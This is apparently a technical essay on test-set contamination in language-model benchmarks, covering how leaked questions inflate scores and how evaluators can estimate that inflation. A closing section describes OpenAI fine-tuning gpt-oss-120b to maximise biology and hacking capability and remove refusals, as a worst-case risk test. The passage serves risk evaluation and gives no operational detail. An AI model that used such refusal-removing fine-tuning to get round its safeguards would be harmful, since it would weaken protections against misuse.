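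*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* reports that AthenaBench, a security benchmark, extends CTIBench with tasks drawn continuously from ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database. An evaluator could use such a source to compare a student's scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of breaking into systems, made a similar comparison for general models and found no consistent advantage on older vulnerabilities. However, its newer group also includes publicly undisclosed flaws, which may differ in difficulty.

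Comparing a model's scores on old and new problems provides little evidence of leaked answers unless the two sets are similarly difficult. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of the challenges in an old capture-the-flag benchmark but only 7.1% of those in live competitions. Leaked solutions or harder live challenges could explain the gap, and the study could not separate the two effects.

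The two tests also need similar rates of faulty questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a test of condensed matter theory. If the share of wrong answer keys is 5 percentage points higher in the fresh test than in the public one, even an uncontaminated student can score almost 5 points lower on the fresh test. This matters less when the evaluator compares gains, because a wrong key lowers the score both before and after training.

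### Altered versions of old questions

Rewriting old questions, as the Zero-CoT Probe does, pairs each new question with its original. Rewriting can still change a question's difficulty, so the evaluator needs to know how much an uncontaminated model's score would change.

MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. They interpret the lower scores as overfitting to the benchmark, but they report no results for an uncontaminated model, so some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

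Comparing similar models helps a little. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the Polish model PLLuM-70B lost substantially more accuracy on altered exam questions than Llama 3.3 70B. That points to a cause specific to PLLuM, but the cause could be sensitivity to wording rather than leakage. A better check is to test altered questions on models with a known leak. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) examines methods of altering benchmarks this way.

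### A control benchmark from the same field

Altered questions and matched fresh tests keep the style of the original benchmark, so they can miss shallow generalization. A control benchmark by other authors can reveal it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance, though their own control for MuSR did not meet this condition.

A recent leak of GPQA shows how such a control can fail. Shortly after the release of Soofi S, an open German-English base model, outsiders found paraphrased GPQA questions in its training data, in both languages. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain the cause in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. GPQA has no training questions, but its only file is labeled "train" by default. The script that collected training questions selected them by that label, so it included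 the whole test.

The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the last main stage of training. The developers were watching the scores but noticed nothing unusual, because the rise was smooth and other scores rose too. Accuracy on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a reasonable control for GPQA, rose by 9.0 points. An evaluator who compared the two gains would have estimated that leaked answers inflated the GPQA Diamond score by about 2 points.

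That estimate could easily be wrong. The dataset was meant to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, so practice on similar material may have raised the control score as well. A one-point gain also represents different amounts of learning on different tests.

### Comparing a student with a clean twin

An evaluator can compare the student with a clean twin, a second student trained the same way but without the leak. One way to make the twin is to use a clean teacher, as in the GPQA laundering experiments. This doesn't detect leaks from test questions in the developer's own list, because both students train on them. Another way is to retrain the student without the suspected items. This doesn't detect data laundering, because the same teacher writes both sets of traces.

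Wang, Li and colleagues show how much a leak can raise scores in such a comparison. They trained one student on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, or 13,735 examples in all. The contaminated student scored 10.8 points higher on average. On GPQA Diamond, it also outscored a student trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

A contaminated model and its clean twin need the same amount of training for a fair comparison. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) starts from a clean model and fine-tunes it again with 660 GSM8K test questions in the data, so comparing the two models would mix the effect of the leak with that of the extra training. Comparing the contaminated model's scores on the 660 leaked questions and the other 659 test questions avoids this problem, but underestimates the inflation if practice on the leaked half also helps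 with the other half, as it does on MuSR.

Droste and colleagues withdrew their GPQA scores and removed the leaked questions from the dataset. They report no retraining, so we still don't know how much of the 11.1-point rise was inflation. They plan to release some intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders could continue training from one of them, with and without the GPQA questions, and compare the results.

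### Private tests

To measure inflation with a private test, an evaluator needs a comparable public test, and the simplest way to get one is to publish half of the questions. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has both public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public set.

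*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Public scores ranged from 0.8 points below the private scores to 9.6 points above them. Nearly every model did better on the public tasks, possibly because those tasks are easier. The differences between models are more informative, with an average gap of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats these gaps as a reason for further checks, not as proof of memorization.

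Private questions can still lose their value. Developers learn a little about the test from each reported score, and if they keep whatever scores well, they gradually fit their models to questions they have never seen. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize contest had reported about 10,000 scores on its private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

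Testing a closed model also sends the questions to its developer, who could train the next teacher on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought this unlikely but held back some finished problems as a precaution.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination and conclude that a private test prevents only direct leakage. Another type arises during evaluation. For example, a model with web access might look up an answer, so they recommend recording this risk with each score.

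### A worked estimate

Suppose that a student's score rises from 30% to 42% on a public test and from 30% to 36% on a matched fresh test. The gains are 12 and 6 points, so the estimated inflation is 6 points. If each test has n questions and the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of this estimate is

SE = √( (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) / n )

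With 198 questions per test, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 6.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. The 95% interval runs from −7 to 19 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 2,200 questions per test.

But the student answers the same questions before and after training, so the evaluator can count how many answers changed. If a share b of the questions went from wrong to right and a share c from right to wrong, the gain is b − c, and its standard error is

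SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose that 36 of the 198 public questions went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, while the corresponding counts on the fresh test were 28 and 16. The gains are still 12 and 6 points, but the standard error of the estimated inflation falls to 4.7 points. About 1,100 questions per test would reduce it to 2 points.

Writing more fresh questions reduces the standard error only up to a point, because the number of public questions is fixed. With 198 public questions, the standard error in this example would still be 3.4 points even with an unlimited number of fresh ones.

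A clean twin gives a more precise estimate because both students answer the same public questions. If the contaminated student gets 24 of the 198 questions right that the clean student misses, and the clean student gets 12 right that the contaminated student misses, the difference is again 6 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points. About 450 questions would reduce the standard error to 2 points, and GPQA Main has 448.

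None of these figures include the variation between training runs. Two students trained on the same data in a different order will score differently, so the evaluator should train several students of each kind.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the public score, the matched score and the difference between them separately for every model, with the uncertainty of each figure. Models differ in what they were trained on, so an average correction would be wrong for most of them.

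### When the teacher is closed

Outside evaluators can't get a copy of a closed teacher trained without the test questions. An older version of the same teacher might work as a substitute if its training data ended before the test came out. However, GPQA dates from November 2023, and a teacher from before then would be much weaker than a current one, so its students would score lower for reasons unrelated to leakage. Today's closed teachers generally have later training cut-offs, so any of them may have seen the questions.

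An evaluator can still build a matched fresh test from questions written after the student's developer finished collecting traces, because those questions cannot be in the traces. The evaluator needs to know only that date, not what the teacher memorized. If the developer doesn't publish the date, the student's release date is a safe substitute.

The fresh test estimates the total inflation but doesn't show whether it came from the teacher's memory or from the developer's own questions. To investigate, a developer could have an open teacher with searchable training data answer the same questions, then train a second student on its traces. If both students gain more on the public test than on the fresh one, the inflation more likely came from the questions. If only the closed teacher's student does, it more likely came from that teacher's memory. The teachers will differ in skill, but a better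 teacher should raise its student's scores on both tests.

### Two errors in judging dangerous capability

Answers that leak into a student's training data make the student look more dangerous than it is. Answers that had already leaked into the base model can cause the opposite error, because they inflate the student's starting score and leave little room for real learning to raise it.

Qin and colleagues found severe leakage of this kind in one of four base models they tested. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the options and correct answers. It reproduced 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA Main this way, while the other three models reproduced none.

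ERNIE scored 59.2% on GPQA Main, or 32.8% when Qin and colleagues counted every reproduced question as wrong. That adjustment probably overstates the inflation, because the model could probably have answered some of those questions anyway. Their figures imply that it answered 118 of the 155 reproduced questions correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). If it would have scored 50% on both groups without the leak, the inflation is about 9 points, compared with 26 under their adjustment. Two of the other models scored 50.9% on the whole test, which makes the 9-point estimate plausible.

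How much learning such a leak can hide depends on the starting score. If training teaches a student to answer a fifth of the questions it used to get wrong, it will gain 10 points from a starting score of 50%, but about 8 from 59%. On HumanEval, ERNIE reproduced 96% of the problems and scored 100%, so further learning could not raise its score. The same limit applies to a test that models have mastered without leaked answers.

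Further training can erase memorized answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning contaminated models on a benchmark's training questions can lower their test scores. A student model could therefore learn something useful and still score lower than before. The models in that study had at most 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

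Leakage in the base model can also create a false gain in skill. The Decoder reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, probably because the model had already seen the problems. Only correct rewards helped on newly generated arithmetic problems. Training can evidently make a model better at using answers it has memorized, so comparing scores before and after training does not always remove the effect of the leak.

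### How OpenAI tested its open models

In 2025, before deciding whether to release two open models, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Their biology training data included GPQA's biology questions and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. High scores on those tests would have meant little, so the researchers evaluated the model mostly with unpublished tests and tests from outside groups. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, biologists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used that could not be found online, then wrote questions about what happens when a step goes wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests.

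On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about the same on average as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On OpenAI's own selection of biology tests, it beat o3 only once, by one point. These comparisons are imprecise because the tests are small. TroubleshootingBench's main comparison uses 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

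Some of the training and test material also came from the same sources. Gryphon Scientific helped create one of the training sets and two of the tests. Another test used modified questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that also supplied some of the training questions. Shallow generalization could therefore have raised some scores. Fine-tuning also removed refusals, so not all of the improvement was new knowledge. The original model had scored zero on one of the Gryphon tests because it refused to answer.

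For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 public capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for testing. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In OpenAI's five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

They also tried distillation, training the model on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and saw no improvement. The professional challenges came from public competitions, so earlier exposure could have hidden a small gain. The simulated networks couldn't reveal a small gain either, because every model scored zero on them.

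According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. Leakage in the fine-tuned model would not undermine this conclusion, because it would make the model look more dangerous than it was.

Leakage in the comparison models is a bigger concern. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk because other open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. If those models had memorized test answers, their scores would overstate what attackers could already do, and the added risk would look smaller than it was. Unpublished tests are especially useful for this comparison because OpenAI could not inspect the other developers' training data.
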